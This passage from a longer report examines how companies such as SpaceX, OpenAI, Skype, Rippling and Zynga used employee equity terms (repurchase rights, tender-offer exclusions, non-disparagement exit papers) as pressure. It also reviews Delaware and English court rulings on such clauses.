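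Mary Russell, a lawyer who specializes in stock options, told TechCrunch that a tender exclusion based on cause sounded unusual. She also thought it unusual for a traditional venture-backed start-up to have the right to buy back vested shares from people who had done nothing wrong. SpaceX kept that right in its new award agreements later the same year, according to the filings.

### The June 2026 restatement

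SpaceX's board adopted the *Amended and Restated 2024 Equity Incentive Plan* on June 10, 2026. The restated plan adds rules for listed shares and leaves most of the board's discretion unchanged.

| Term | December 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Board may decide that an amendment does not materially impair rights | Yes | Yes |
| Good-faith board decisions are final | Yes | Yes |
| Options end on dismissal for Cause | Yes | Yes |
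| Company decides what is Cause in its sole discretion | Yes | Yes |
| Fair market value | Set by the board | Closing market price while the shares are listed |
| Repurchase of vested shares | Award agreements may allow it | Clause removed |
| Price for vested shares | Fair market value | Clause removed |
| Recovery of shares for misconduct | No clause | Board may add it to award agreements |

The new definition of fair market value removes the board's control over the price while the shares trade on an exchange. This is the most useful change in the document for a holder worried that the company will buy back their shares at a low price.

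The new section 8(l) is less reassuring. It covers clawback policies, including those under Rule 10D-1, a securities rule that makes listed companies recover certain executive pay after accounting errors. But it also lets the board add other recovery terms to an award agreement, including a right to take back shares "upon the occurrence of misconduct". The plan does not define misconduct, require a dismissal, or set a price or a time limit for taking back shares.

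A clause that used all of this permission could be broader than the old repurchase right, which lasted six months and paid full value except after a dismissal for Cause. The restated plan comes without new award agreements, which would show whether SpaceX has used the permission. SpaceX would normally need the holder's consent to add such a clause to an existing award. The board could try to avoid this by finding that the clause did not materially impair the holder's rights, but it would struggle to do so in good faith.

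### What a listing removes and what it leaves

SpaceX's papers show that a listing affects the four levers very differently. The table covers awards made on the December 2024 terms.

| Lever | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Options end on dismissal for Cause; shares may be forfeited after an unauthorized transfer | The option rule remains; the forfeiture rule has no stated end |
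| Repurchase at a low price | $0 after dismissal for Cause, if the award agreement prevails | The repurchase right ends |
| Exclusion from a sale | The company must consent to most sales | Staff can normally sell on the market after a lock-up |
| Worse terms within a sale | The company can set them when it arranges a sale | The market sets the price, but a lock-up delays sales |

A lock-up is a period after a listing in which existing holders may not sell their shares. SpaceX's award agreements set this period at 180 days, or longer if certain market rules require it. The repurchase right and the right of first refusal expire on the day of the initial public offering (IPO), when the company first offers its shares to the public.

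The requirement for company consent has no such expiry date. Read literally, it would make employees get the board's permission for every sale on the stock exchange. The drafters cannot have intended this, because a 180-day lock-up would be pointless if staff still needed permission on day 181. SpaceX may also have lifted the restriction in its bylaws or in a separate notice. Even so, a holder would be wise to get written confirmation before selling, because an unauthorized transfer can lead to forfeiture.

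The option rule is the most important term that still applies after the listing. In an invented example, an engineer has vested options to buy 10,000 shares at $20 each and owns another 5,000 shares outright. If the shares are worth $100 each, her options are worth 10,000 × ($100 − $20) = $800,000 and her shares are worth $500,000. If she were dismissed for Cause before the listing, she could lose all $1.3 million, assuming the $0 price holds. After the listing, she would keep the shares but still lose the $800,000 in options.

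She could protect the options by exercising them while she still works there. Before the listing, she would need $200,000, plus any tax, to buy shares that she might not be able to sell and that the company might take for $0. Once the shares trade publicly, the option agreement lets her pay the exercise price from the proceeds of a sale, if the company permits this. After the lock-up, she could exercise and sell the same day. Staff who exercise as soon as they can therefore have much less to lose by speaking out than colleagues who wait.

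Older awards need a separate check. When SpaceX restated the plan, awards covering about 113 million shares were still outstanding under its 2015 plan, and they keep that plan's terms. The repurchase right in the newer award agreements expired, but some older repurchase rights may not have.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's equity plans became public in October 2026, when the company filed them with its listing papers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists them among 14 material contracts in the filing. Staff and outsiders can now check whether the plans let Anthropic decide what counts as Cause, end vested options or take back shares, and whether any such power ended with the listing.

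Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class E stock, which the company issues to employees other than its co-founders. The stock carries votes on certain limited matters and no economic rights. According to Rijo, employees lose it if they join a competitor. They would lose influence but no money, and criticizing the company is not the stated trigger.

A listing can also involve choices about who sells first. Before Anthropic filed, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was planning to let existing holders sell some stock in the offering and was considering longer lock-ups than usual. The registration statement provided for sales by named stockholders. When only some holders can sell in an offering, the others must wait, much as they would if a company excluded them from a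 tender offer.

Anthropic's chief financial officer did not have to wait long to sell shares. In *SEC Form 4*, Rao (2026) reported exercising options on 830,000 shares at $1.30 each on November 27 and selling them the same day for about $90 to $92 each. The filing does not show when other employees could sell, because lock-up terms can differ between holders.

OpenAI's current equity plan and award agreements remain unpublished, and SpaceX's documents are not evidence of what they contain.

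## Reported cases of equity used as pressure

OpenAI is the best-documented case of an AI company using staff equity as pressure. For years it told departing staff that they could lose their vested units unless they signed its exit papers. No published report names anyone who lost them, so the case is mainly about threats and who could sell units and when. At Skype, by contrast, a former employee lost the value of his vested options.

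### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI had linked exit documents to equity since 2019, as its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, acknowledged in a message to staff that Vox obtained. In a separation letter, the company told departing employees that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units.

Besides releasing claims, departing employees had to promise never to criticize OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed. According to Vox's first report, published on May 17, 2024 and quoted on software developer Willison's blog, they could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign, or if they signed and later broke the promise. Someone who signed therefore remained at risk for as long as they held units.

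In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. The Aestas agreement allowed 60 days, so on its wording neither person would have lost anything when the seven days ended. But they needed a release that OpenAI found acceptable, and once the first offer expired, they depended on the company to make another. One of them asked for an extra week to review the papers, and a representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another departing employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity", and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

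Most former employees gave in, according to Vox, but one declined to sign the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent him new papers, in which it wrote that unless he signed he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in other sales that it arranged. This threat replaced the warning that it could cancel his units. CNBC saw the same wording and a condition that sellers must comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI".

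The new threat, exclusion from sales, was milder on paper than cancelling units but harder to fight. A holder can ask a court to restore cancelled units, but an excluded holder still has their units, and the Aestas agreement let the manager choose who could sell. In 2024 no listing was in prospect, so an excluded holder faced a long wait to sell. Departing employees sign a release only once, but the requirement to comply with company policies had no end date, so OpenAI could reassess their compliance before every tender.

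### The apology and the release

On May 18, 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He apologized for the provision and said he had not known about it. Kwon told staff that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier.

Kwon's account is hard to reconcile with his signature on the separation letter that contains the 60-day requirement. An executive is less likely to overlook a plain sentence in a letter to departing staff than a clause deep in a long LLC agreement.

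In a May 23 memo to former employees, which CNBC viewed, OpenAI acknowledged that the recipient "may have been informed" that keeping vested units required a release with a non-disparagement provision. This is the clearest evidence that the threat was company practice rather than one personnel officer's improvisation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI promised it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed. OpenAI also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release people from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

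A mutual clause also stops the company from criticizing the former employee. Bloomberg reported that the release covered a majority of past employees, but the number who still have a mutual clause is not public. Senior staff are usually best able to negotiate such terms, so those who still have one may include people who know a great deal about the company.

The memo dealt with cancellation but did not resolve the question of tenders. In late May a former employee emailed OpenAI to ask whether, and in what circumstances, it would exclude people from tenders or force them to sell at fair market value. He told CNBC in June that he had not received an answer. OpenAI said it was responding to individual inquiries.

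### Tender rules before June 2024

OpenAI held three tenders between mid-2021 and March 2024. It described its rules in an internal document that it circulated to reassure staff, and CNBC obtained the document.

| Seller | How they could sell | Limit in at least two tenders |
|---|---|---|
| Current employee | In the tender | $10 million |
| Former employee | Typically months after current staff | $2 million |
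| Former employee at a competitor | In a separate deal with OpenAI or an investor it had approved | Not reported |

At a constant price, a current employee with $10 million of vested units could sell them all in one tender, but a former employee would need five. OpenAI aimed to hold roughly one tender a year, so the former employee's last sale would come about four years after the first. These limits on sales applied to former employees whether or not they had criticized OpenAI. But they made former employees depend on the company for longer, because it could exclude them from any later tender.

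OpenAI told CNBC that it had never canceled vested equity or required a repurchase at $0, and nothing published contradicts this. The same would probably be true if the threats had worked, since a company has little reason to cancel equity when most people sign. However, Quartz quotes OpenAI as saying that it had left equity alone "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". If so, at least some people refused to sign and kept their units.

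The company also said that "all eligible current and former employees" had received offers to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". It did not expect this to change. The mention of what they signed was an important addition, because an earlier statement to Vox had mentioned only where people worked.

This reply leaves room for unequal treatment, because two people can receive the same price per unit while one sells $2 million and the other $10 million. It also covers only "eligible" people, and OpenAI decided who was eligible. If the statement is accurate, the company had threatened the man who refused to sign with something it had never done to anyone, which would make the threat a bluff, but he had no way of knowing this.

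OpenAI had a better reason for separating people who worked at competitors. It wrote that the law required it to share certain information with everyone in the same tender. In earlier tenders it had disclosed detailed financial data and non-public information about its deals with Microsoft, including some that were still under negotiation. A company can reasonably want to keep such information from a rival's staff.

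OpenAI separated other former employees for administrative reasons. It wanted to avoid delaying the sale for current staff, and to know how much current staff would sell before it committed to terms for these former employees. This explains why the former employees sold later, but it would explain their lower limit only if buyers had little money left by then. The limit was $2 million in at least two tenders, which looks more like a fixed rule than a calculation of what remained.

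Larry Albukerk, whose firm EB Exchange helps tech workers sell shares before their company goes public, told CNBC that employees notice how their company treats people who have left, and that they eventually leave too. A rule for former staff can therefore influence current staff.

### The June 2024 reversal

OpenAI changed its rules in June 2024, after CNBC's first report. CNBC reported that OpenAI, in a document shared through its equity software, promised current and former staff the same sales limit. Former employees working at competitors would join the official tender on the same terms as other former employees. The company also promised not to enforce forced redemption.

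The one exception was that current staff would have priority if a tender was oversubscribed, meaning that holders wanted to sell more than buyers had agreed to buy. A company that uses tenders to keep employees has an ordinary reason for such a rule.

The document also left open who could take part in donation rounds, in which staff could give vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit. OpenAI had indicated that the rounds would probably be for current employees only. It later opened one to current and former employees with eligible shares, according to *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*, a summary by the news aggregator Feedbagel.

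### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

Three later tenders provide a partial test.

| | December 2024 | October 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | SoftBank | Several outside investors | OpenAI |
| Limit per person | $10 million | $30 million | Not reported |
| Former staff included | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size | Up to $1.6 billion | $6.6 billion | About $7 billion |
| Oversubscribed | Possible | Apparently not | Not reported |

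#### December 2024

Goldman reported that about 400 current and former employees could take part in the December 2024 tender. Together they held $2 billion of eligible stock. If they had all tried to sell everything, $400 million of stock would have gone unsold, all of it held by former staff.

Suppose former staff held $800 million of the eligible stock, an invented figure. In a full sale, current staff would have sold all of their $1.2 billion, and former staff only half of theirs. Under an equal cutback, everyone would have sold 80% of their stock.

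Under the new rules, former staff were sure of selling only $2 million each, compared with $10 million for eligible current staff. In the worst case, the limits would therefore have been the same as before. The new rules were still an improvement, because former staff could each sell up to $10 million if demand allowed.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to use the exception. The company completed a $1.5 billion tender in 2024, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. If that figure is exact and refers to this sale, SoftBank had money left over and former staff did not need to sell less. But the figure may be rounded, or it may be the size OpenAI originally planned.

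The change for people at competitors seems to have been real. Goldman noted that three Anthropic founders who left OpenAI in 2021, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, appeared to meet the criteria for selling. It is not publicly known whether they sold anything.

#### October 2025

More than 600 people sold OpenAI stock in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI had tripled the per-person limit to $30 million at investors' request. About 75 people reached that limit, and together they sold roughly $2.25 billion, a third of the total.

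Staff sold less equity than OpenAI had allowed, so the priority rule probably made no difference. They may have sold less because they were confident in the company's future, as a source told Fortune.

The sources give different eligibility rules for the sale, though neither rule depends on what a person has said about OpenAI. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, reported before the sale that participants needed at least two years at the company. The Decoder writes that they had to have held their shares for two years. Someone who left after 18 months but kept their shares for four years would be ineligible under the first rule but eligible under the second.

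#### August 2026

Neither CTech nor 金融界 mentions a limit per person, an order of priority or any exclusions in the August 2026 tender. OpenAI was the buyer in that tender. When it buys, it sets the budget itself instead of with outside investors, so it has more control over whether a tender is oversubscribed and the exception applies.

#### What remains unknown

These reports support the promises to include former employees and, in December 2024, to give them the same stated limit as current staff. But none of the reports divides the sales between current and former staff or counts the people OpenAI turned away, so they cannot show whether OpenAI treated its critics like everyone else.

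In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to hear their views in Musk's lawsuit against the company (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit agreements. Markov, who worked at Anthropic by then, said that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity.

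Markov was therefore a public critic, a competitor's employee and an OpenAI equity holder six months before the October 2025 tender. If he met the service or holding requirement and OpenAI let him sell on the usual terms, that would be good evidence that it had kept its word. No report covers whether he tried to sell. The financial risk he described came from Musk's lawsuit, which he feared would reduce the value of his equity if it succeeded.

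### Skype: a repurchase right that removed the gain

Skype did carry out a harsh term: the repurchase right that left its former employee Yee Lee with no gain on his vested options.

Skype's *Stock Option Grant Agreement* (2010) gave Lee options on 750 shares at $255.52 each. A fifth had vested when he resigned after about a year, so he could buy 150 shares for $38,328. But under the repurchase right that Om.co described, the investors could then buy the shares back for the same amount. In *How employees get screwed in private equity deals*, Lee (2011) recounts that a Skype lawyer told him his options had "no financial value".

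The option agreement includes a standard confirmation that the holder has received the partnership agreement. But even a careful reader might have had an outdated copy, because Lee's option agreement is from June 2010 and the version of the partnership agreement that Skype made public, Skype (2010), is an amended one from September. The amended version has a separate article on the company's right to buy back a partner's units.

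Primack (2011) reports in *Skype* that the company and its investors saw the arrangement as a way to align interests. Staff would be paid when the investors were, which meant staying until the company was sold. Two corporate lawyers told Primack that such terms were not uncommon at companies owned by private equity firms. He still thought the terms seemed like a punishment for leaving, because Skype could have given the vested options some value. He also found that many employees who had come from eBay, Skype's previous owner, had more typical options.

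Lee lost his gain because he resigned. As far as the reports show, he had not criticized Skype publicly before then, so this is not a case of retaliation for speech. But it shows that a company may enforce a severe equity term even against someone with a small holding, and even when doing so somewhat harms its reputation.

### Rippling: exclusion for working at a rival

The human resources software company Rippling excluded some former staff from a $590 million tender in 2024. The ban covered anyone working for one of eight rivals, according to Axios' *Rippling bans share sales by ex-employees who now work for rivals* (2024). Rippling's reason, much like OpenAI's, was that sellers would receive confidential financial information.

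Axios considered the ban defensible but thought the reason given for it was overstated. A serious competitor would already know the broad state of Rippling's finances, and a confidentiality agreement was unlikely to prevent leaks when hundreds of people received the documents. OpenAI's practice is another reason to doubt that a complete ban was necessary. OpenAI's old rules already gave competitors' staff a separate way to sell, and it later agreed to include them in the tender.

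The following year Rippling sued Deel, one of the rivals on its list, alleging that Deel had hired a spy inside Rippling. Axios' *Rippling and Deel fracas pulls in a third "unicorn"* (2025) reports that Deel denied this and countersued. The allegation makes Rippling's general worry about rivals easier to understand, but it does little to justify the ban, because a spy inside the company would not need the tender documents.

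The excluded staff kept their equity. Other sellers could offer up to 25% of their vested holdings, according to Global Village Space's *Rippling's giant tender offer excludes former employees at competitors*, so the excluded staff missed the chance to sell at most a quarter of theirs. Rippling's valuation rose from $13.5 billion in the 2024 tender to $16.8 billion in May 2025. Anyone who could sell at the later valuation might have gained by waiting, but it is unclear whether Rippling let the excluded staff into the $200 million tender it held that month.

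Holders wanted to sell more than $2 billion of shares in Rippling's 2024 tender, over three times what buyers would take, so Rippling could exclude people without leaving its buyers short of shares. In an undersubscribed tender, the same ban would have left investors with fewer shares to buy, and they might have objected.

Most companies do not invite former employees to their tender offers, according to Axios. The exclusion of one critic would be hard to spot at those companies, but easier at OpenAI, which has promised to include former employees.

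### Zynga: a disputed threat to unvested equity

In November 2011, the Wall Street Journal reported that executives at the game developer Zynga had told certain employees to surrender some shares or lose their jobs. Zynga was preparing to go public, which could have made large shareholders rich. Fox News' *Zynga leans on workers to surrender pre-IPO shares* reproduces part of the story.

Zynga's chief executive, Mark Pincus, told staff that the Journal's story put the company "in a false and skewed light", according to PocketGamer.biz's *Zynga dismisses claims company forced staff to relinquish pre-IPO shares*. In Primack's account, Zynga moved weak performers into other jobs instead of dismissing them, and transferred some of their unvested options to their replacements. GamesIndustry.biz's *Zynga CEO responds to "false" Wall Street Journal article* explains that vested options were unaffected.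 Cifaldi (2011) reports that two employees in the Journal's story hired lawyers and gave up only some of their unvested shares.

The accounts agree that Zynga sought unvested equity. Fortune's *Zynga's stock scandal* (2011) points out that unvested options disappear when an employee quits or is fired. Zynga could therefore have taken the options by firing their holders. Any company whose staff have unvested equity has similar leverage without a special clause, and that leverage is stronger over current employees than over those who have already left.

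### Threats, exclusions and losses compared

The cases differ in what the company threatened, what it did and why.

| Case | Threat | Exclusion from a sale | Actual loss | Reported trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit papers | Cancellation, then exclusion from tenders | None confirmed | None confirmed | Refusing to sign, or later criticizing the company |
| OpenAI's old tender rules | None reported | Competitors' staff used a separate channel | Former staff had less access to cash; the amount is unknown | Leaving or joining a competitor |
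| Skype, 2011 | None reported before Lee left | None reported | Any gain on 150 vested options | Resigning |
| Rippling, 2024 | None reported | Former staff at eight rivals | A chance to sell; they kept their equity | Joining a rival |
| Zynga, 2011 | Dismissal, which Pincus disputed | None reported | Some unvested shares, from two employees | Performance |

Only OpenAI's exit papers tied equity directly to criticism, and the reports include no confirmed loss of equity under those papers. The confirmed losses and exclusions in the other cases had different triggers. The reports are therefore good evidence that companies threaten vested equity to prevent criticism and sometimes enforce harsh equity terms, but they include no confirmed case of a company taking vested equity from someone for criticizing it.

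### How common is this, and how many people stayed silent?

These few cases cannot show how common the practice is. Reporters learned of them from leaked documents or public complaints, and they are more likely to investigate a famous company than an obscure one. Confidentiality clauses also hide cases. OpenAI's exit provision had been in place for about five years when Vox reported on it.

Secrecy can greatly reduce the number of reported cases even when companies' conduct stays the same. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 companies each threaten 50 departing employees. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of telling a reporter, the chance that at least one employee at a given company does so is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. On average, the public would hear of about four of the 10 companies. If a confidentiality clause reduces each employee's chance to 0.1%, the figure for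 each company falls to about 5%, and the public would probably hear of one company or none.

The number of people who stayed silent is even harder to estimate. Vox found that most former employees gave in, but there is no published count, and signing doesn't show that someone suppressed a criticism. Some people who signed had nothing critical to say. Others might have kept quiet anyway, out of loyalty to colleagues or fear of harming their careers. A count of signers would also miss any employees who decided not to raise a concern years before leaving, because exit papers would not record that decision.

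The 12 former employees who came forward in April 2025 had serious criticisms and were willing to make them after OpenAI's release. But they were responding partly to OpenAI's plans to restructure, so it is unclear how many would have spoken earlier without the exit agreements. People willing to join a public court filing are also probably not typical of those who left.

OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many departing employees received the old exit papers, how many signed them, and how many people it excluded from each tender offer. Even complete figures would not show what signers would otherwise have said. To estimate that, researchers need to compare similar people who face different threats.

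## What courts and regulators have allowed

Most rulings on these equity terms come from Delaware, because many US companies incorporate there and choose its law for their contracts. The equity holders in the leading cases had retired, resigned, joined a rival or fallen out with their business partners. None had lost equity for criticizing the company, so a critic would have to argue by analogy to those cases.

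The critic could bring a contract claim, arguing that the company misused the discretion its documents gave it. They could also bring a retaliation claim, arguing that a statute forbids the company from punishing this kind of speech, even if the contract allows it.

### What an LLC agreement can waive

Directors of a Delaware corporation owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. Managers of a Delaware LLC owe similar duties, but section 18-1101(c) of the state's LLC Act lets the LLC agreement remove them. The agreement cannot eliminate the implied covenant of good faith, a duty that courts read into contracts.

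A judge applying the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing looks for a gap in the contract and asks what the parties would have agreed about it when they signed, not whether the company behaved decently. A clause that gives the company very broad power leaves few gaps, so the covenant often gives little protection to the holders who need it most.

An express promise of good faith is usually more useful. Laster (2025) explains in *Tatum v. Fairstead Affordable LLC* that such a promise binds people even if the agreement abolishes their fiduciary duties. If the contract doesn't define good faith, judges infer from people's actions whether they honestly tried to serve the company's interests. OpenAI's Aestas agreement had a good-faith test in its "materially adverse" clause but none in its tender clause.

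### Nemec v. Shrader: a redemption just before a sale

Joseph Nemec retired from the consulting firm Booz Allen in March 2006 with 76,000 shares. He could sell them back to the company at book value for two years, after which the company could buy them at that price at any time.

By the time the two years ended, Booz Allen had agreed on a price with the private equity firm Carlyle for its government business. The board knew the deal would bring shareholders more than $700 a share. In April 2008 the company redeemed Nemec's shares for about $162.46 each, and the sale closed on July 31. If the company had waited, his 76,000 shares would have brought him at least $537.54 more each, or about $40.9 million in total.

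A second retired partner, Gerd Wittkemper, lost his remaining shares in the same way. Together the two redemptions moved nearly $60 million to the other shareholders. In March, Booz Allen's chief executive had told Nemec that letting both men keep their stock until the sale closed was an "easy moral decision".

In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled 3–2 against the retirees, without a trial. The court held that the implied covenant could not contradict an express right to redeem shares. The majority reasoned that the covenant covers only developments that nobody could have anticipated, and that long-term shareholders of a firm that advised on mergers could have foreseen that someone might want to buy it.

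They also rejected the claim that the directors had breached their fiduciary duties. The right to redeem came only from the stock plan, so the plan alone defined the directors' duties when they exercised that right. Staff who hold equity in corporations such as SpaceX and the restructured OpenAI may therefore be unable to rely on fiduciary duties to challenge a repurchase right in an award agreement.

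The two dissenting justices, Jacobs and Berger, thought a company using a contractual power must further some legitimate interest of its own. They argued that Booz Allen had no such interest because the redemption only moved money from some shareholders to others. The majority replied that if the directors had left the $60 million with the retirees, the working shareholders might have sued them for favoritism.

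One could object that Booz Allen wanted money for its remaining shareholders and was not trying to punish anyone. How much this distinction matters in a tender offer probably depends on demand. If the offer is oversubscribed, excluding a critic lets other people sell more, and the company can give the same answer as the majority in *Nemec*. If it is undersubscribed, the exclusion doesn't help other sellers, and the dissenters' question is much harder to answer. The company could still argue that it wanted to keep confidential tender documents from someone who talks to reporters.

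The dissent cites *Desert Equities v. Morgan Stanley Leveraged Equity* (1993), an older case that is closer to the critic's position. In that case, a general partner could exclude investors from a deal if their participation would have a material adverse effect. One investor alleged that the partner had excluded it in retaliation for a lawsuit. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the partner had to use its discretion reasonably, and that reasonableness was a question of fact.

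However, that contract stated a ground for exclusion that a court could test. A tender clause that states no ground is harder to challenge. Even the *Nemec* dissenters accepted that a contract could expressly let a party act for any reason or no reason.

### Companies that broke their own terms

Holders have done much better when the company ignored a standard or procedure in its own documents.

#### A "final and binding" valuation

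Cornelius Walker was the first chief financial officer of Foundation Risk Partners, an insurance broker that the private equity firm Warburg Pincus controlled. He stepped down in 2020 but kept 360,000 profit-sharing units. When a buyer showed interest in the company in late 2021, his colleagues began calculating his share of the proceeds. One of them sent the company's lawyer spreadsheets, wrote "This is fun!" and mentioned "new thoughts on how to treat Cory's situation."

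In February 2022 the company's general partner issued 612,700 new units, none of them to Walker. New units shared only in value above a threshold, so a low threshold would dilute his stake sooner. The general partner set the threshold at $110.7 million, using a two-month-old valuation.

In *Walker v. FRP Investors GP, LLC*, Zurn (2025) held that the general partner had breached the partnership agreement, even though the agreement gave it "full and complete discretion" over the business and made its decisions on fair market value "final and binding". A more specific clause required a "reasonable determination" of value immediately before the issue, and Warburg's own cautious estimates had risen by about $100 million since the old valuation. Walker won $416,248.93, about a fifth of what he had claimed, and had already received $50.7 million for his equity.

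The ruling helps holders only if their contract sets a standard, and a company can leave the standard out of its next agreement. *Protecting GP Discretion in Valuing Incentive Units* (Weinstein, Ross and Ranga, 2025), published within three months of the ruling, draws lessons from the case for general partners.

A company also cannot ask a court to defer to a decision that its plan administrator never made. After an employee named Lundberg moved from a solar company to an affiliate, the employer cancelled his awards, citing a "final and binding" interpretation by the plan's administrator. In a post-trial opinion, a Delaware court found that the administrator had never made that interpretation and that the cancellation breached the plan. Equity holders at SpaceX, where good-faith board decisions are final, would therefore have reason to ask when the board decided and what it considered.

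#### Cause declared after a resignation

SpaceX's plan sets no deadline for deciding that someone left for Cause. *Tatum* suggests where a Delaware court might draw the line.

John Tatum built a tax-credit business for the housing investor Fairstead and held 5.25% of the company that ran it. He resigned in October 2021. Fairstead accepted, made him work through his notice period, and then used its right to buy his equity. The contract required an appraisal, but Fairstead offered him $1.3 million instead.

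After Tatum refused the offer, Fairstead wrote in June 2022 that it had terminated him for cause, effective May 2021, and that he had forfeited all his equity. Its chief executive admitted at trial that the company took this position only after Tatum's refusal.

Laster held that Fairstead could not recharacterize Tatum's resignation as a departure for cause. Fairstead based its finding of cause on his plans to leave and start a rival business, but it had known the relevant details when it accepted his resignation. The court awarded Tatum $7,864,949 for the equity, about six times the offer. It also found that the people who controlled Fairstead had breached an express promise of good faith by inventing a dishonest reason to harm him.

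The result might have been different if Tatum had hidden something. In *Metro Storage v. Harron* (2022), which Fairstead cited, an employer could rely on misconduct discovered only after the employee left. An engineer who openly criticizes her employer before she resigns is therefore safer from a later finding of Cause than one who leaks in secret and is identified after she leaves.

Tatum lost on one point. He had breached his employment agreement by downloading company files, and he owed Fairstead the cost of investigating the downloads. But the court found nothing improper in his keeping his annual reviews and valuations of his own units. This difference matters to critics who are collecting evidence.

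#### A power in the wrong document

Tatum's colleague William Blodgett had behaved worse. An arbitrator found that he had shared confidential information with possible backers of a new business. Fairstead dismissed him for cause and cancelled all his equity, but the arbitrator interpreted his employment agreement to let the company cancel only his interests in pending deals.

Fairstead argued that its LLC agreements also gave it a right to cancel. In *Fairstead Capital Management LLC v. Blodgett*, Laster (2026) found no such right in them, so cancelling Blodgett's interests in the other deals was a breach. According to HRD's *Court limits employer's right to cancel fired exec's equity for cause*, the judge also warned about companies that put employment-style restrictions in LLC agreements to benefit from Delaware's contract-friendly law.

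If the right document does contain the power, a valid finding of Cause can cost the holder a lot of money. National Law Review's *Music Industry Executive Lawsuit Against Record Label Partially Dismissed* describes an award agreement that let the company buy vested units for $0.10 each after a dismissal for cause. In *Buck v. Viking Holding*, as Judge Adams recounts, the company paid a former finance chief $0 for his units, and he disputed its reasons for dismissing him. Such cases tend to depend on whether the company really had cause, so the holder has a specific issue to contest.

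### Forfeiture for joining a competitor

Two rulings in 2024 made it easier for companies to take equity from people who leave for a rival. In January the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, in which a financial firm had withheld distributions from six former partners because they competed with it. A lower court had called the clause allowing this an unreasonable restraint of trade. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges should not review such clauses for reasonableness "absent extraordinary circumstances", in the words of Mayer Brown's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Forfeiture-for-Competition Provision in Limited Partnership Agreement* (2024).

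Traynor opens the opinion in *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* by saying that Delaware courts hold freedom of contract in high, even "reverential", regard. The court's reasoning relies on what lawyers call the employee choice doctrine. An ordinary noncompete can stop a person from working for a rival, but a forfeiture clause leaves them free to take the job if they accept the forfeiture.

The case concerned partners in a limited partnership, so it was unclear whether the same rule could apply to ordinary employees. In December the court held that it could, in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (Seitz, 2024). Rutledge was a plant manager earning $109,000 a year at LKQ, an auto parts company, when he resigned and joined a competitor. LKQ demanded the proceeds of all the shares he had received under its share unit agreements and sold over eight years, which came to hundreds of thousands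 of dollars. The court advised the federal court hearing the dispute that the rule applies outside partnerships, even when the company wants back money it has already paid.

#### Would the same rule cover criticism?

A company could structure a forfeiture clause for criticism the same way, so that former staff may criticize the company but lose their equity if they do. It could then argue that a person who accepted the grant on those terms should accept the loss.

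The comparison has weaknesses. The court upheld forfeiture for competing partly because the public does not lose the employee's services, but a clause that persuades an engineer to keep quiet about a dangerous product deprives the public of information. Seitz also describes the doctrine as applying to employees who left voluntarily, and leaves open whether courts should review a clawback so extreme that an unsophisticated employee has no real choice. No contract can override a statute that protects certain reports.

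Timing could matter too. Rutledge's forfeiture terms were in the agreements that granted him the units, whereas OpenAI presented its non-disparagement terms only when people left. A court enforcing the original agreement would first have to find that it included a promise not to disparage the company.

A clause about competition may also apply to some critics, even if it doesn't mention speech. LKQ's clause covered any business "otherwise prejudicial to or in conflict with the interests of the Company". Such wording could cover a former employee who joined a start-up that tests AI models and publishes unflattering results. The court did not have to interpret the phrase, because Rutledge had joined an ordinary competitor.

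Losing equity does not necessarily end the holder's obligations. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in the case of Doorly, a former employee who had forfeited his vested and unvested units after being dismissed for cause. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Rules Restrictive Covenants Survive Forfeiture* (2026) explains that the forfeiture did not cancel the confidentiality and noncompete promises he had made in return for the units, because the units had some value when he made those promises. By the same logic, a company might take a critic's equity and still enforce a non-disparagement promise the critic had made to get it.

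### England's test of rational discretion

English courts look more closely at how a company reaches a decision. In *Braganza v. BP Shipping* (2015), an engineer had disappeared from a tanker at sea. His contract provided a death benefit unless, in the company's opinion, his wilful act had caused his death. BP decided that he had probably killed himself and refused to pay his widow.

The UK Supreme Court ruled 3–2 for the widow. It held that a party with this kind of discretion must consider relevant matters, ignore irrelevant ones and avoid a result that no reasonable decision-maker could reach. BP did not have strong enough evidence for a finding as serious and improbable as suicide.

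The High Court applied this test to equity in *Watson v. Watchfinder.co.uk* (2017). Three holders of share options could exercise them only with the consent of a majority of the board. The company claimed that this gave the board an absolute veto. The judge disagreed, found that the board had never properly considered the matter, and ordered the company to honor the options.

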